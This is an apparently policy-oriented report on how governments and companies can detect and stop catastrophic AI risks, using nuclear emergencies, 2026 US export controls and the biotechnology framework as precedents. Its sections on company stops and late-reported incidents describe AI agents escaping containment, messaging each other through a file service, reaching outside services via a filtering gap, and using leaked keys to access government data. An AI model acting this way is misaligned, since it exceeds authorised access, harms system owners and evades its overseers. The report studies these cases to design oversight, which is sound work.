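Outside reviewers are well suited to checking methods and thresholds. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the threshold and decides which models meet it, with nobody qualified to catch an error. It proposes that federally funded research centres such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, which already have secure buildings and cleared staff, check the assessments while the agencies keep the final decision. These centres take no money from AI developers but depend on contracts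 from the defence agencies whose work they would review, so they would be more independent of the industry than of the government.

The 1995 radiation committee had neither problem, because its members were independent and had full access, but most of the harm it examined was decades old. Britain has a permanent Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation, usually a senior barrister, who sees classified material and writes reports that ministers must put before Parliament. A similar reviewer could check each year whether an AI agency's secret reasons match its public ones.

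Outside review doesn't help a company find out why officials passed it over for early access. To address this, the federation proposes that NIST consult the security agencies and then publish the criteria for becoming a trusted partner. The partners' names and what they do with the models could stay secret.

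## Detecting a catastrophic risk and stopping it in time

A reviewer can judge a secret decision a year later, but in an emergency officials may have only hours to act, and some of what they believe will turn out to be wrong. Governments worry about AI emergencies such as a released model that helps people attack a power grid or an agent that escapes a developer's test environment. Stopping either one takes five steps.

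| Step | Legal power | Knowledge | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting | A right to see the developer's tests and monitoring, or a law that makes the developer report | What normal behaviour looks like, so that an alarm stands out | Minutes for an escaped agent, days or weeks for a dangerous skill that appears in tests |
| Deciding | A law that names who decides | How likely the harm is, and what a stop would cost | Hours |
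| Ordering | Authority to bind this company to this action | Which users, servers or training runs to stop | Minutes |
| Checking compliance | Access to the developer's systems | How a company could seem to stop without stopping | Hours at first, then continuously |
| Lifting the order | Authority to end it, with a stated test for doing so | Whether the repair works | Days or weeks |

A government that can't do one of these steps has to rely on the company for it. Companies now do nearly all the detecting, and their tools are imperfect. Anthropic tested its own monitoring ten times against the same 40 specially designed simulated attacks. The monitoring missed half of the attacks in all ten runs and caught only eight in all ten, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026).

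### Three Mile Island

The best-documented emergency under a specialised regulator began at about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979 at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant near Harrisburg, Pennsylvania. Cooling pumps stopped in the second of its two reactors, which shut itself down as designed. A relief valve then opened to let out pressure and stuck open. A light in the control room showed only that the system had sent the signal to close the valve, so the operators thought it had closed. Water drained out for more than two hours. A reading from another instrument led the operators to think the system held too much water, so they cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted.

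The regulator, the NRC, had no inspector at the plant. At about 7 a.m. the company phoned the NRC's regional office and reached an answering service, because the staff were still travelling to work. For the next two days the five commissioners were in central Washington and their engineers were several miles away in Bethesda, Maryland. During that time both had trouble getting through to the control room.

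On the morning of Friday 30 March, the plant released radioactive gas, and a helicopter measured 1,200 millirem an hour directly above the vent. By coincidence, an official in Bethesda had just calculated the same figure for ground level outside the plant. His colleagues took the helicopter's reading as confirmation, and one of them phoned the state's emergency office to recommend evacuating people as far as ten miles away. Pennsylvania's radiation experts knew the reading came from directly above the vent and disagreed with the recommendation, but a county official had already warned residents on the radio that they might have to leave.

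Governor Dick Thornburgh phoned the NRC's chairman, Joseph Hendrie, who told him that no evacuation was necessary. Hendrie told his fellow commissioners that morning that he and the governor were "like a couple of blind men staggering around making decisions". Around midday, on Hendrie's advice, Thornburgh suggested that pregnant women and preschool children within five miles of the plant leave. A later survey estimated that about 144,000 people left.

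President Jimmy Carter, who had trained in the Navy's nuclear programme, spoke to both men that morning. He sent Harold Denton, the NRC's head of reactor regulation, to the plant as his personal representative. Denton arrived by helicopter that afternoon with about a dozen specialists, and the White House set up direct telephone lines for them. Denton briefed the governor in person and became the only official who spoke to the press about the reactor.

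That morning, in Bethesda, Denton had been among those who favoured an evacuation. His judgement improved because he could now question the operators and read the instruments himself. The president gave him transport, telephones and the authority to speak for everyone, while the regulator's staff provided the technical knowledge.

Confusion continued in Bethesda, where engineers feared over the weekend that a hydrogen bubble in the reactor vessel would collect enough oxygen to explode. A news agency reported that this could happen within days. Victor Stello, who was at the site with Denton, correctly thought the calculation was wrong because the hydrogen in the water would combine with any free oxygen. He and the Bethesda engineers were still arguing on Sunday when Carter arrived to tour the control room.

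### One administrator or five commissioners

Carter appointed a commission of inquiry led by John Kemeny. In October 1979 it reported that the NRC, as then organised, could not ensure an acceptable level of safety. It found that the commissioners' role in the emergency was unclear and that nobody was clearly in charge. It proposed replacing the five commissioners with a single administrator, whom the president would appoint and could dismiss. The NRC's own inquiry, led by Mitchell Rogovin, also recommended a single administrator.

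Carter kept the commission, but his Reorganization Plan No. 1 of 1980 transferred all its emergency functions to the chairman, including declaring an emergency, issuing orders and advising the public. These powers cover an emergency at a particular facility that the NRC regulates. The chairman has to follow the commission's policies, keep the other members informed as far as possible, and give them a full report afterwards.

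This division of power is a good model for AI oversight, because five commissioners can spend a year debating a rule and one person can then act on it at any hour. But the chairman's emergency power carries risks. In March 2011 the chairman, Gregory Jaczko, used it to respond to the Fukushima accident, although the NRC did not regulate the plant, and other commissioners complained that he had not made clear to them that he was using it. He also wrongly told Congress that a spent fuel pool at the plant had lost all its water, and recommended that Americans within 50 miles leave. Congress later required the chairman to notify it and the other commissioners within a day of using the power.

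Lifting a shutdown order can take much longer than issuing one. The other reactor at Three Mile Island was closed for refuelling on the day of the accident and was not damaged. The NRC ordered it to stay closed, and it restarted only in October 1985, more than six years later, after hearings, lawsuits and repairs. The NRC had no quick way to establish that the operator was now competent, and local people had strong reasons to contest its judgment.

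### The prime minister at Fukushima

A 1999 act put Japan's prime minister in charge of nuclear emergencies. He was responsible for declaring an emergency and leading its headquarters, and could instruct both ministries and the plant's owner. After the tsunami on 11 March 2011, TEPCO, the owner of Fukushima Daiichi, reported at 4:45 p.m. that it might have lost the ability to cool some of the plant's reactors. Prime Minister Naoto Kan declared the emergency at 7:03 p.m., after questioning officials about the law and attending a meeting of party leaders. Within a day he widened the evacuation zone from three kilometres to 20.

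Kan had little expert help. The head of the nuclear safety agency had studied economics and could not answer his technical questions. The earthquake had disabled the local emergency centre from which officials were supposed to run the response. Early on 12 March, Kan flew to the plant to press its manager, Masao Yoshida, to release steam from the first reactor. On the way, the chairman of the advisory Nuclear Safety Commission told him that there would be no hydrogen explosion, but the reactor's building exploded that afternoon.

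That evening Kan asked whether cooling the reactor with seawater could restart the nuclear reaction. A TEPCO executive in his office then phoned Yoshida and told him to stop pumping until the prime minister agreed. Yoshida announced a stop so that TEPCO's headquarters would hear it, but quietly told his staff to continue. If he had obeyed, the cooling would have paused because the head of government had asked a question.

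Kan's strongest claim to have helped rests on what he did on 15 March. TEPCO's president had phoned ministers during the night, and they took him to mean that he wanted to withdraw everyone from the plant. Kan summoned him, then went to TEPCO's headquarters before dawn, told the executives that withdrawal was out of the question and set up a joint response office there.

The inquiries disagreed about that morning. Parliament's commission found no evidence that TEPCO had planned a complete withdrawal, though it criticised the company president's vague calls. It concluded that the prime minister's office had disrupted the chain of command and taken up the plant manager's time. The government's own inquiry also doubted the withdrawal story, and judged that a national leader should not normally intervene directly at a plant because this can confuse staff and delay decisions. A private inquiry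 led by the journalist Yoichi Funabashi also faulted Kan's micromanagement, but Funabashi said Kan had "saved Japan" by going to TEPCO and demanding that it not give up.

Kan probably helped by ending the doubt about whether TEPCO would stay and by putting officials and engineers in one room. Only someone with his authority could easily have done either. He did harm when he or his staff intervened in engineering questions. When Japan rebuilt its nuclear regulator in 2012, Parliament divided responsibility in much the same way. The prime minister still leads the emergency headquarters but may not overrule the regulator's technical judgements about plant safety.

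### The American export controls of June 2026

In May 2026, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand*, the White House was considering a formal role in vetting new models. Some officials wanted the government to see models before release but not to block them. Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June, followed that approach by setting up only voluntary reviews. Ten days later, the government forced two models off the market.

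Anthropic had just released Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Someone at another American company had told senior officials about a way round the safeguards that could have given users the models' full hacking abilities. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised concerns with the White House. Amazon is a large investor in Anthropic. At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, requiring a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own employees, could use either model anywhere in the world. *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by News Times, adds that Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from Americans on short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone.

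The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Lutnick relied on two legal powers. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a regulation lets his department require a licence where military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia might use an item. Reuters (2026), which saw the letter, reports that he cited the fear of such use.

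Both grounds were new for AI. The department had never treated a model itself as a controlled technology, and three of its published opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, held that remote use of software is not an export. A pending bill in Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that it lacked that power. The military intelligence rule normally applies to particular countries, but the letter covered every foreigner. One of Anthropic's customers, which has employees in Canada, sued to have the order set aside.

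Anthropic also disputed the technical case. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it wrote that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow trick, which amounted to asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. According to Anthropic, the flaws the model found were minor and already known, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could find them too. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but the government has published no evidence against it, so outsiders cannot tell whether the order prevented a serious attack or interrupted ordinary work.

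Transformer reports that the expert centre, CAISI, had only a small part in the decision. Its director, Chris Fall, received a briefing on the models' abilities and, after the order, held technical meetings with Anthropic and administration officials. Transformer attributes the decision to a contest for influence among David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser; Susie Wiles, Trump's chief of staff; Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent; and several business leaders. By its account, Lutnick had less influence than his signature suggests. Wiles and Bessent later pressed the Commerce Department to help reopen access.

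On 26 June, Lutnick exempted Anthropic's foreign employees and certain "trusted partners" from the licence rule for Mythos 5. He withdrew the rule for both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing it. According to Fortune (2026), he said the government had spent the time making sure Fable had "alignment" with American interests. He did not name a test that the models had failed on 12 June and passed on 30 June.

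The other decision that month involved no order. OpenAI showed officials its plans for GPT-5.6 before the launch and, at their request, released it on 26 June only to the small group already mentioned. Altman posted that this was "bad news". On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch. No official has publicly taken responsibility for the delay or the approval, and Transformer describes CAISI's part in them as peripheral. The government had not yet finished the voluntary framework meant to govern such requests.

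### Licensing without a statute

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) that these steps amount to licensing, even though the president's order disclaimed any mandatory licensing. Officials now decide who gets a model early and when the public can have it, and a company thinking of refusing knows what happened to Anthropic. The Center worries most about abuse. A president could favour a rival of a company he dislikes, or give his own party early access before an election.

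The administration's fullest reply came from Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau. S&P Global (2026) reports that he told a House committee in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks, and that assessment was CAISI's role. His bureau did not need the agreement of the State, Defense and Energy departments, because this type of letter follows a different procedure from a licence application. He also warned that companies that avoided the voluntary route knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal".

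Kessler may well be right that the law allows a letter without a review by other departments, and skipping that review saves time in an emergency. But his last remark supports the Center's charge, since a scheme is hardly voluntary if officials mention the penalty for staying out. His account of CAISI is also hard to reconcile with Transformer's. They could both be accurate if CAISI did produce an assessment but the people who decided gave it little attention.

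The two sides disagree less than this suggests about whether a government should be able to stop a model. The Center accepts that the June action may have been legitimate, and it wants Congress to grant a temporary power to restrict models, subject to disclosure, court review and a possible congressional override. Anthropic also wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases, under a transparent, fair statute grounded in technical facts. The European Union's AI Act already lets the Commission order a provider to restrict a general-purpose model.

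A statute would also fix a gap in the power that Lutnick used. Export law controls who receives something. That suits a model on public sale, but an agent that escapes from a developer's own training system harms people without any export. The government could perhaps use the developer's foreign staff as a pretext, as the June letter did with Anthropic's, but Congress did not write the law to stop a training run.

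### How companies stop their own models

Several of the most serious incidents of 2026 began inside developers' research systems. In July, OpenAI's models got past the controls meant to keep them offline during a hacking test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. They used an internal file service to leave messages for one another. On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had paused some training for two weeks. Under a new rule announced at the same time, when monitoring raises an alarm, staff must pause the work unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false (Fortune, 2026).

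The next test of OpenAI's new rule came on 20 September, when a model in training found a gap in the filtering of the system that looks up internet addresses and used it to send questions to an outside chatbot. Drawing on the company's report, Stan (2026) writes in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* that an alert went off about 12 minutes after the first successful question, and an employee acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic stop then failed, and staff ended the run by hand about two and a half hours after the alert, five times the rule's limit.

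OpenAI says its wider pause ran from 20 September to 1 October, although the public learned of it only on 25 September. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), the pause covered training, testing and any tool use by OpenAI's most capable models. OpenAI promised never to resume training the model involved. It resumed the other paused work after finding the cause and adding two independent layers of blocking.

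In November, OpenAI described its new arrangements in *Managing frontier AI risk*. Frontier training now runs without an internet connection, and OpenAI has its strongest models keep trying to break out so that staff can find the gaps. A separate page, *Control Room*, explains the central system that stops research work. The system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of someone deciding to intervene. Output also stops if the system itself fails.

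*OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), an article on the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, explains that this is better than the earlier arrangement because the stop acts on the computers that run the model, so it doesn't depend on whether a researcher remembered to build a stop into a program. The remaining 35-second delay comes from a stored copy of the permission check, and the company is trying to shorten that delay.

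The table compares the government's two interventions with OpenAI's September pause.

| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 | OpenAI's pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decided | Lutnick signed, after officials and business leaders had argued the matter | Officials who have not come forward | OpenAI |
| Legal basis | Export control law, used in a new way | None, only a request | None needed |
| Time to take effect | Hours | In force from launch | 2.5 hours from the alert to stop the agent |
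| Time until lifted | 18 days | 12 days | 11 days |

A government letter can't stop a model in 35 seconds, and officials shouldn't try to match that speed. A company knows which computers run its model, and the government mostly doesn't. But OpenAI's system covers its research computers, and a public release is harder to stop because a popular model runs in data centres around the world that the developer may not control. A company can also choose not to shut its model down. In September, OpenAI lost two and a half hours even after its own monitoring had raised an alert, so the delay came from people and unreliable software.

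This suggests that the law should leave the switch with the company and give a public official the right to order its use. Two American bills differ on who should make that decision. The AI Kill Switch Act, from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would let the Homeland Security secretary order a company to slow or shut down a dangerous system. Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would leave the decision with the companies, and Senator Rand Paul blocked it in September. Neither has become law.

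An official who gives such an order needs to know whether the company obeyed. Anyone could see that Fable had gone offline, but outsiders cannot confirm that a training run has stopped. Records from a system such as Control Room would be good evidence if an inspector could read them and the company could not edit them. The Center for a New American Security, another Washington think tank, proposed a stronger check in 2024, according to Axios. AI chips would need a valid authorisation to run, so a government could cut off a developer's computing power. Current chips would need hardening against tampering, and all the countries with such chips would have to cooperate.

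### Incidents that governments heard of late

Governments cannot respond to an emergency that nobody has told them about. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent bypassed restrictions on an Australian government website for Medicare statistics, and Australian authorities learned of it in September. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had read individual patients' records. American agencies had a similar experience. On 25 September, OpenAI disclosed that over the summer its agents had used developers' keys found online to obtain Census Bureau data, and had reposted public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission elsewhere.

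Transluce, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, also reported that week that agents, apparently OpenAI's, had tried and failed to hack into an Education Department website. Condon (2026) writes in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that OpenAI has not confirmed this and that the department found no evidence of any effect. No American department is known to have spotted any of these episodes before a company or an outside group did.

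A report can be late because the company delayed telling the government or because it discovered the incident late, and the two need different remedies. A reporting deadline addresses the first but doesn't make a company look for incidents. OpenAI has since started looking for them. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reported in September that the company was introducing a process for staff to raise such cases. Under its current policy, any employee can nominate an incident for publication, and an internal safety group settles disagreements. This is an improvement, though the company still decides what to tell the public.

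A White House task force is preparing a notification protocol for AI incidents, and the rules that followed Three Mile Island are a good precedent. The NRC put direct telephone lines into nuclear plants, staffed an operations centre around the clock, and required operators to report an emergency within an hour of declaring it. It also defined classes of emergency in advance, so operators did not have to decide during an accident whether to report it. An AI protocol needs a similar list of reportable incidents, such as any unauthorised access to someone else's system, and a duty to warn the organisation whose system it was. Without that duty, Washington could hear of an incident within an hour while the affected party waited three months, as Australia did.

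The body that receives the reports needs experience with incidents more than closeness to the president. China's main framework for AI safety, updated in September 2025, came partly from the national team that responds to computer network emergencies, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025). Britain's AISI similarly works with the country's cyber security centre.

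### Speed, accuracy and the leader's part

People who want AI oversight near the head of government often argue that only the top of government has the capacity a crisis needs. The record supports a narrower claim, that a leader can move other departments, other governments and reluctant companies. Carter got telephones and a spokesman to Pennsylvania within hours, and Kan got an evacuation order out the same night. In September 2026, Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed to share information on AI dangers, which no testing centre could have arranged.

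Leaders could help much less with working out what was happening inside the machine. Kan could not learn from his visit whether the building would explode, and Denton became useful once he reached the plant. In the June decision, access to the president brought business leaders into the argument but left the testers with little part in it. Being close to the head of government also does nothing to improve detection, which depends on monitoring inside the companies.

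An agency can act quickly and still be wrong. The NRC's staff recommended an evacuation within minutes, based on a misread number, and Jaczko gave Congress a wrong answer about a pool he had never seen. But waiting for certainty can be a worse mistake. Suppose a three-day halt of a model costs $50 million, and the attack it might prevent would do $100 billion of damage. The halt is worth its cost if it has more than a 0.05% chance of preventing the attack. A six-month halt at the same daily rate costs about $3 billion, so it needs more than a 3% chance. Evidence too weak to justify a six-month halt can therefore still justify a three-day one.

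An emergency law can follow the same calculation. A named official could stop a model for a few days on a credible warning, and the order would lapse unless the expert testers supported an extension in writing. OpenAI's 30-minute rule is similar, because work stops unless someone can show that the alarm is false. The June order, by contrast, stayed in force until Anthropic negotiated its end, and no public document sets out what evidence would have ended it sooner.

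None of this helps if the leader doesn't want to act. In September, during OpenAI's pause, Trump told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" because it was ahead of China. Condon reports that Trump thinks fears about AI are overblown. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that a few days later his vice president, JD Vance, praised working with AI companies over regulating them. The same administration had shut down Anthropic's models in June, so it is sometimes willing to act, but the reliability of a power that a president controls depends on his interest in using it. The AI Kill Switch Act would not solve this, since the president can dismiss the Homeland Security secretary at any time.

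States offer a partial substitute. Stan reports that on 18 September California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed an order for the state to work towards its own mechanism for shutting down the most capable models, with regular tests of that mechanism. Most of the leading developers have their headquarters in California, though Congress could still override state law.

American mine safety law offers a better approach. An inspector who finds an imminent danger must immediately order everyone out of the affected part of the mine, without asking a superior, and the owner can appeal afterwards. The evacuation doesn't depend on a politician's willingness to act. AI testers could have a similar duty to stop a dangerous model, though a mine inspector can measure gas with an instrument, while a tester who finds that a model can help with a pathogen has to judge how much it helps. A mistaken order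 would also affect far more people than one mine's workers. Those are reasons to limit the stop to a few days and to dangers that the law describes in advance. A president could still tell the testers' superiors to lift the stop, but one of them would have to sign the order.

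## Dividing a technology among existing regulators

Mine inspectors can order everyone out of a mine on their own authority because they know mines and the law already gives them the power. Supporters of sectoral regulation want most AI oversight to work the same way. The existing regulators of medicines, aircraft, banks and power grids would oversee AI in their own fields, and the government would not need a new agency.

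### What sectoral regulators bring

Suppose a hospital buys a chatbot that suggests drug doses. An AI tester can measure how often the dose is wrong. A medicines regulator also knows how wrong a dose has to be to hurt someone, which patients are most at risk, and how often tired doctors make the same mistake. Without that knowledge, it is hard to tell whether a 2% error rate is acceptable, because the same rate could be very dangerous for chemotherapy but an improvement for skin cream.

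Existing regulators also have legal powers they can already use. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can keep a medical device off the market, aviation regulators can ground an aircraft, and bank supervisors can order a bank to stop an unsafe practice. A new AI agency would need a statute and staff, and it would probably take years of lawsuits to establish the extent of its powers.

The same model can be harmless in an advertising office and dangerous in an intensive care unit, which is a reason to assess AI systems in the settings where people use them. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) uses this to argue against rules for general-purpose models as such. Because these models share no purpose, a single rule for all of them would have to rely on technical properties such as size or computing power, which don't correspond to any particular harm.

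Dividing the work also limits the damage from a bad regulator. A developer that wanted weak rules everywhere would have to win over a dozen agencies, and a foolish rule from the banking regulator would not affect hospitals. In the United States, this protection now works better against companies than against the president. Since *Trump v. Slaughter*, the president can dismiss the heads of nearly all these agencies, so dividing the work no longer stops a president from directing them, though each agency must be instructed separately.

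### The White House and British versions

The Trump administration recommended legislation based on this approach in March 2026. The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asks Congress not to create "any new federal rulemaking body to regulate AI" and to rely instead on existing regulators with expertise in each subject, along with standards written by industry. The National Governors Association's *In Summary* (2026) traces the recommendations to a December 2025 executive order, in which the president asked for a uniform federal policy that would override conflicting state laws.

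The administration's one recommendation specific to frontier models is that Congress ensure national security agencies have enough technical capacity to understand what the models can do, and that they plan for any dangers in consultation with the developers. This covers measurement but does not give anyone the job of setting rules for developers. The administration also wants to bar states from regulating AI development, arguing that it crosses state lines and affects foreign policy. States would keep their general laws on fraud, consumer protection and child safety.

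Britain had already tried a similar approach. In March 2023 Rishi Sunak's government published a white paper with five principles: safety, transparency, fairness, accountability, and the ability to challenge a decision. Each regulator was to apply them in its own field under its existing powers, while a team in the science department looked for gaps. Ministers expected to later give regulators a legal duty to consider the principles, but no such law followed.

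Regulators were also short of money. In February 2024 the government announced £10 million to help them build up their AI skills, and asked the main ones to publish their plans by the end of April. A dozen regulators sharing the money equally would each have received a single payment of about £830,000, while AISI gets £66 million every year. In May 2024 the Commons science committee judged the £10 million clearly insufficient. In January 2025 the AI Opportunities Action Plan, which the entrepreneur Matt Clifford wrote for the next government, still recommended funding for regulators' AI skills.

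Labour won the July 2024 election promising binding rules for the few companies that build the most powerful models, but Parliament has passed none. The sectoral approach survives in Britain mainly because nothing has replaced it. The British experience is weak evidence of whether the approach works, because the regulators had no duty to carry it out and little money to do so. The United States has tried the approach for far longer with genetic engineering, using agencies that did have legal powers.

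### The Coordinated Framework for Biotechnology

In the early 1970s scientists learned to move genes from one organism to another. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's main funder of medical research, issued safety guidelines in 1976, but they bound only institutions that took NIH money. By the early 1980s companies wanted to sell engineered products and test some of them outdoors. The Reagan administration formed a working group in 1984 to decide whether the country needed a new law.

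The group decided that it mostly did not. The resulting policy, the *Coordinated Framework for Regulation of Biotechnology* (1986) from the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), gives two reasons. Existing health and safety laws could protect the public sooner than new legislation, and the products had so many uses that a single statute did not seem workable. Supporters of sectoral AI regulation now make both arguments. The working group also wanted to avoid holding back "an infant industry", and in announcing the policy, the White House (1986) forecast that biotechnology would become a major industrial force.

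The framework assigned products by their use. The FDA regulated food and medicines, the Agriculture Department regulated plants, animals and agricultural pests, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) regulated pesticides and most other engineered microbes. One agency handled each use where possible. If several had a claim, the framework usually named a lead agency, and the agencies agreed to let each other's scientists join their reviews. A crop that made its own insecticide still went to all three agencies, because it was a plant, a pesticide and a food.

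An interagency committee was meant to keep definitions and scientific standards consistent. Officials had first proposed a board with the power to review the agencies' work, but Hoffmann (1989) notes that the committee they created could only coordinate and advise. It could not settle disagreements between agencies about a product.

The framework worked well in several ways. The government had a working policy two years after the group first met, and companies could look up which agency to approach. Medicines fitted easily into drug law. In 2016 the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine found no evidence that engineered foods on the market were riskier to eat than conventional ones. That could mean the agencies did their job or most of these foods were never very dangerous, and the framework's record isn't enough to tell which.

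Products that didn't fit the old categories had a harder time.

| Product | Who handled it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Virus-resistant Rainbow papaya | Agriculture Department, EPA and FDA | All three finished by 1997, and Hawaiian farmers were planting it in 1998 |
| StarLink maize | EPA, which approved it only for animal feed | It turned up in taco shells in 2000, and companies recalled about 300 products |
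| Fast-growing salmon | FDA, which treated the inserted DNA as an animal drug | Approval in 2015, 20 years after the company first applied |
| Mosquitoes engineered to spread less disease or have fewer offspring | FDA, EPA and Agriculture Department all had possible claims | Agencies passed them around for nearly ten years |
| Herbicide-tolerant bluegrass | Nobody reviewed the plant's effects outdoors | In 2011 the Agriculture Department found that it had no power over the grass |

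The bluegrass case revealed a true gap in regulation. The Agriculture Department's authority rested on a law about plant pests, and the grass contained no genetic material from any pest. The EPA regulated the herbicide but not the grass, and the grass was not intended as food. The company had not hidden anything or broken any rule.

StarLink maize exposed a different gap between regulators. The EPA was unsure whether one of the maize's proteins could cause allergies, so it did not approve the crop for human food. But it could not supervise every farm and grain elevator where StarLink might mix with other maize, and the FDA became heavily involved only after an outside group had found StarLink in shops. Government scientists later found no evidence that it had caused allergic reactions in the people they tested. The EPA stopped approving crops for animal feed alone.

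The delays were just as much a result of the division. Engineered insects could count as animal drugs, pesticides or threats to agriculture, and each category had its own forms and tests. The final report of the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, reissued in NSCEB (2026), compares the engineered mosquitoes with similar ones modified without biotechnology, which went only to the EPA and won approval in five years. The papaya moved faster although it went through three agencies, which suggests that the number of reviewers matters less than whether each knows what it is responsible for. It also helped that a virus was destroying Hawaii's crop and that the Agriculture Department had supported the research.

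### Research that product laws missed

Fogleman (1987), in *Regulating Science*, objected that Congress had written the laws behind the framework for finished products, while some of the risk came from experiments. This weakness matters more for AI. Fogleman thought the worst problem was the assumption that engineered organisms could go outdoors without detailed review if they had no disease-causing source and no genes from a distant relative.

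In 1985 Advanced Genetic Sciences, a Californian firm, injected engineered bacteria into trees on its roof before it had permission to test them outdoors. The bacteria were meant to protect crops from frost, and the experiment did no known harm. The EPA used its pesticide powers to fine the company $20,000, which it later reduced to $13,000. The agency could apply an old law to a research experiment, but only because the bacteria had been classed as a pesticide, and it acted only after the release.

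### Reviews and a proposed office beside the president

The government has revised the framework several times without replacing it. According to the Future of Life Institute, the 1992 update directed agencies to look at the product rather than the process that made it. In 2015 the Obama administration began another review. The White House's *Improving Transparency and Ensuring Continued Safety in Biotechnology* described a system that protected health and the environment but whose rules, spread over three agencies, were hard for the public to understand. After three public meetings, the White House proposed an update in 2016 and completed it in January 2017. The update clarified each agency's role but gave none of them new powers.

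The Agriculture Department tried to fix part of the problem itself in 2020, when it exempted some engineered plants from review and sped up decisions on others. A federal court struck the rule down in 2024, and developers went back to the older permit process.

The biotechnology commission is the most ambitious of the reviewers. The Congressional Research Service's *National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology* (2025) describes it as an independent commission in the legislative branch, and its members include four sitting members of Congress. In its April 2025 report it counted more than 15 federal offices and programmes with a part in regulating biotechnology, and found that none could settle a dispute over jurisdiction. It proposed a National Biotechnology Coordination Office in the Executive Office of the President, with these features:

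- The president would appoint its director, who would be the president's main adviser on biotechnology and would also hold a post in the White House budget office, overseeing biotechnology spending across departments.
- A deputy director would coordinate regulation, but the FDA, the EPA and the Agriculture Department would keep their legal powers.
- If the three could not agree on who should review a product and how, the budget office's regulatory review unit would decide and enforce the answer.
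- Developers would apply through one website, and regulators could try out new review methods in short trials.
- Each agency involved would name a senior official for biotechnology, and the office would report to Congress every year.

Under this design the president gets an adviser and someone to settle which agency handles a product, but no licensing authority, so a role near the head of government does not require a single regulator. Choosing the agency is still a considerable power. If one agency would take five years to review a mosquito and another ten, whoever picks the agency decides a large part of the outcome.

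The office would also have to promote biotechnology, since its first purpose is to keep the United States ahead of China. Leaving safety decisions with the agencies reduces the danger of a double mandate, but the person who writes the industrial strategy would also influence the regulators' budgets. The commission's main concern is slow approval, so it collected stories of delay, and its report covers much less about products such as StarLink or the bluegrass, which received too little review.

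The Special Competitive Studies Project's *AI Governance Authority Options Memo* (2023) considered a similar office for AI. The project, a Washington think tank, wanted sectoral regulators to remain in charge, with a new body to help them identify high-consequence uses. Its analysts thought a White House unit would be neutral ground between departments and that, because it could not regulate, the work would stay with the experts. They also warned that it could not compel independent agencies to comply, but that objection is much weaker now that the president reviews those agencies' rules and can remove most of their heads. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, chairs the project and also sits on the biotechnology commission, so the two proposals are not entirely independent evidence.

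### Overlap and its opposite

*Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space* (Freeman and Rossi, 2012) explains why such overlaps are normal. Each committee in Congress wants the agency it oversees to have a share of a new subject, and lawmakers who disagree can compromise by giving power to two agencies with different leanings. Later Congresses add more duties, so Congress may never have voted for the arrangement as a whole.

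Freeman and Rossi separate four situations that people often lump together as duplication:

1. Two agencies do the same job. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission both enforce competition law.
2. Agencies do similar jobs for different products, as in food safety, where the FDA handles most foods and the Agriculture Department handles meat and poultry.
3. Agencies with different missions have to cooperate, as park rangers and border guards do on federal land along the frontier.
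4. Several agencies must all agree before something can happen, such as building a power line across federal land.

Sectoral regulation of AI would mostly divide the problem among agencies, each responsible for its own part. Freeman and Rossi argue that the weakness of this arrangement is that every agency can do its part well while nobody is responsible for the whole. Before the 2008 financial crisis, American regulators divided finance by type of institution. Some institutions had no federal regulator, and nobody was responsible for risks that spread from one firm to the next. In 2010 Congress kept the separate regulators and added a council to look for such risks.

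Merging agencies does not always solve coordination problems. After the attacks of September 2001, Congress combined more than 40 agencies and offices in the Department of Homeland Security, but disputes over drug trafficking and immigration continued. Freeman and Rossi conclude that a merger often moves a coordination problem inside the new agency. In a reply, Biber (2012) adds that governments will always have to choose between combining decisions and splitting them up.

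Gaps get less attention than overlaps. The legal scholar Jacob Gersen (2006) uses the word "underlapping" for jurisdictions that leave something out. Agencies sometimes deny that they have a power, though people usually assume that they seize any within reach. Gersen's *Designing Agencies* (2011) cites the EPA, which insisted that it had no authority over greenhouse gases until the Supreme Court disagreed in 2007, and the FDA, which denied for many years that it could regulate tobacco. An agency may prefer to avoid a subject that is controversial or that would consume its budget. An AI risk that no regulator wants could therefore go unregulated even where the law is broad enough to cover it.

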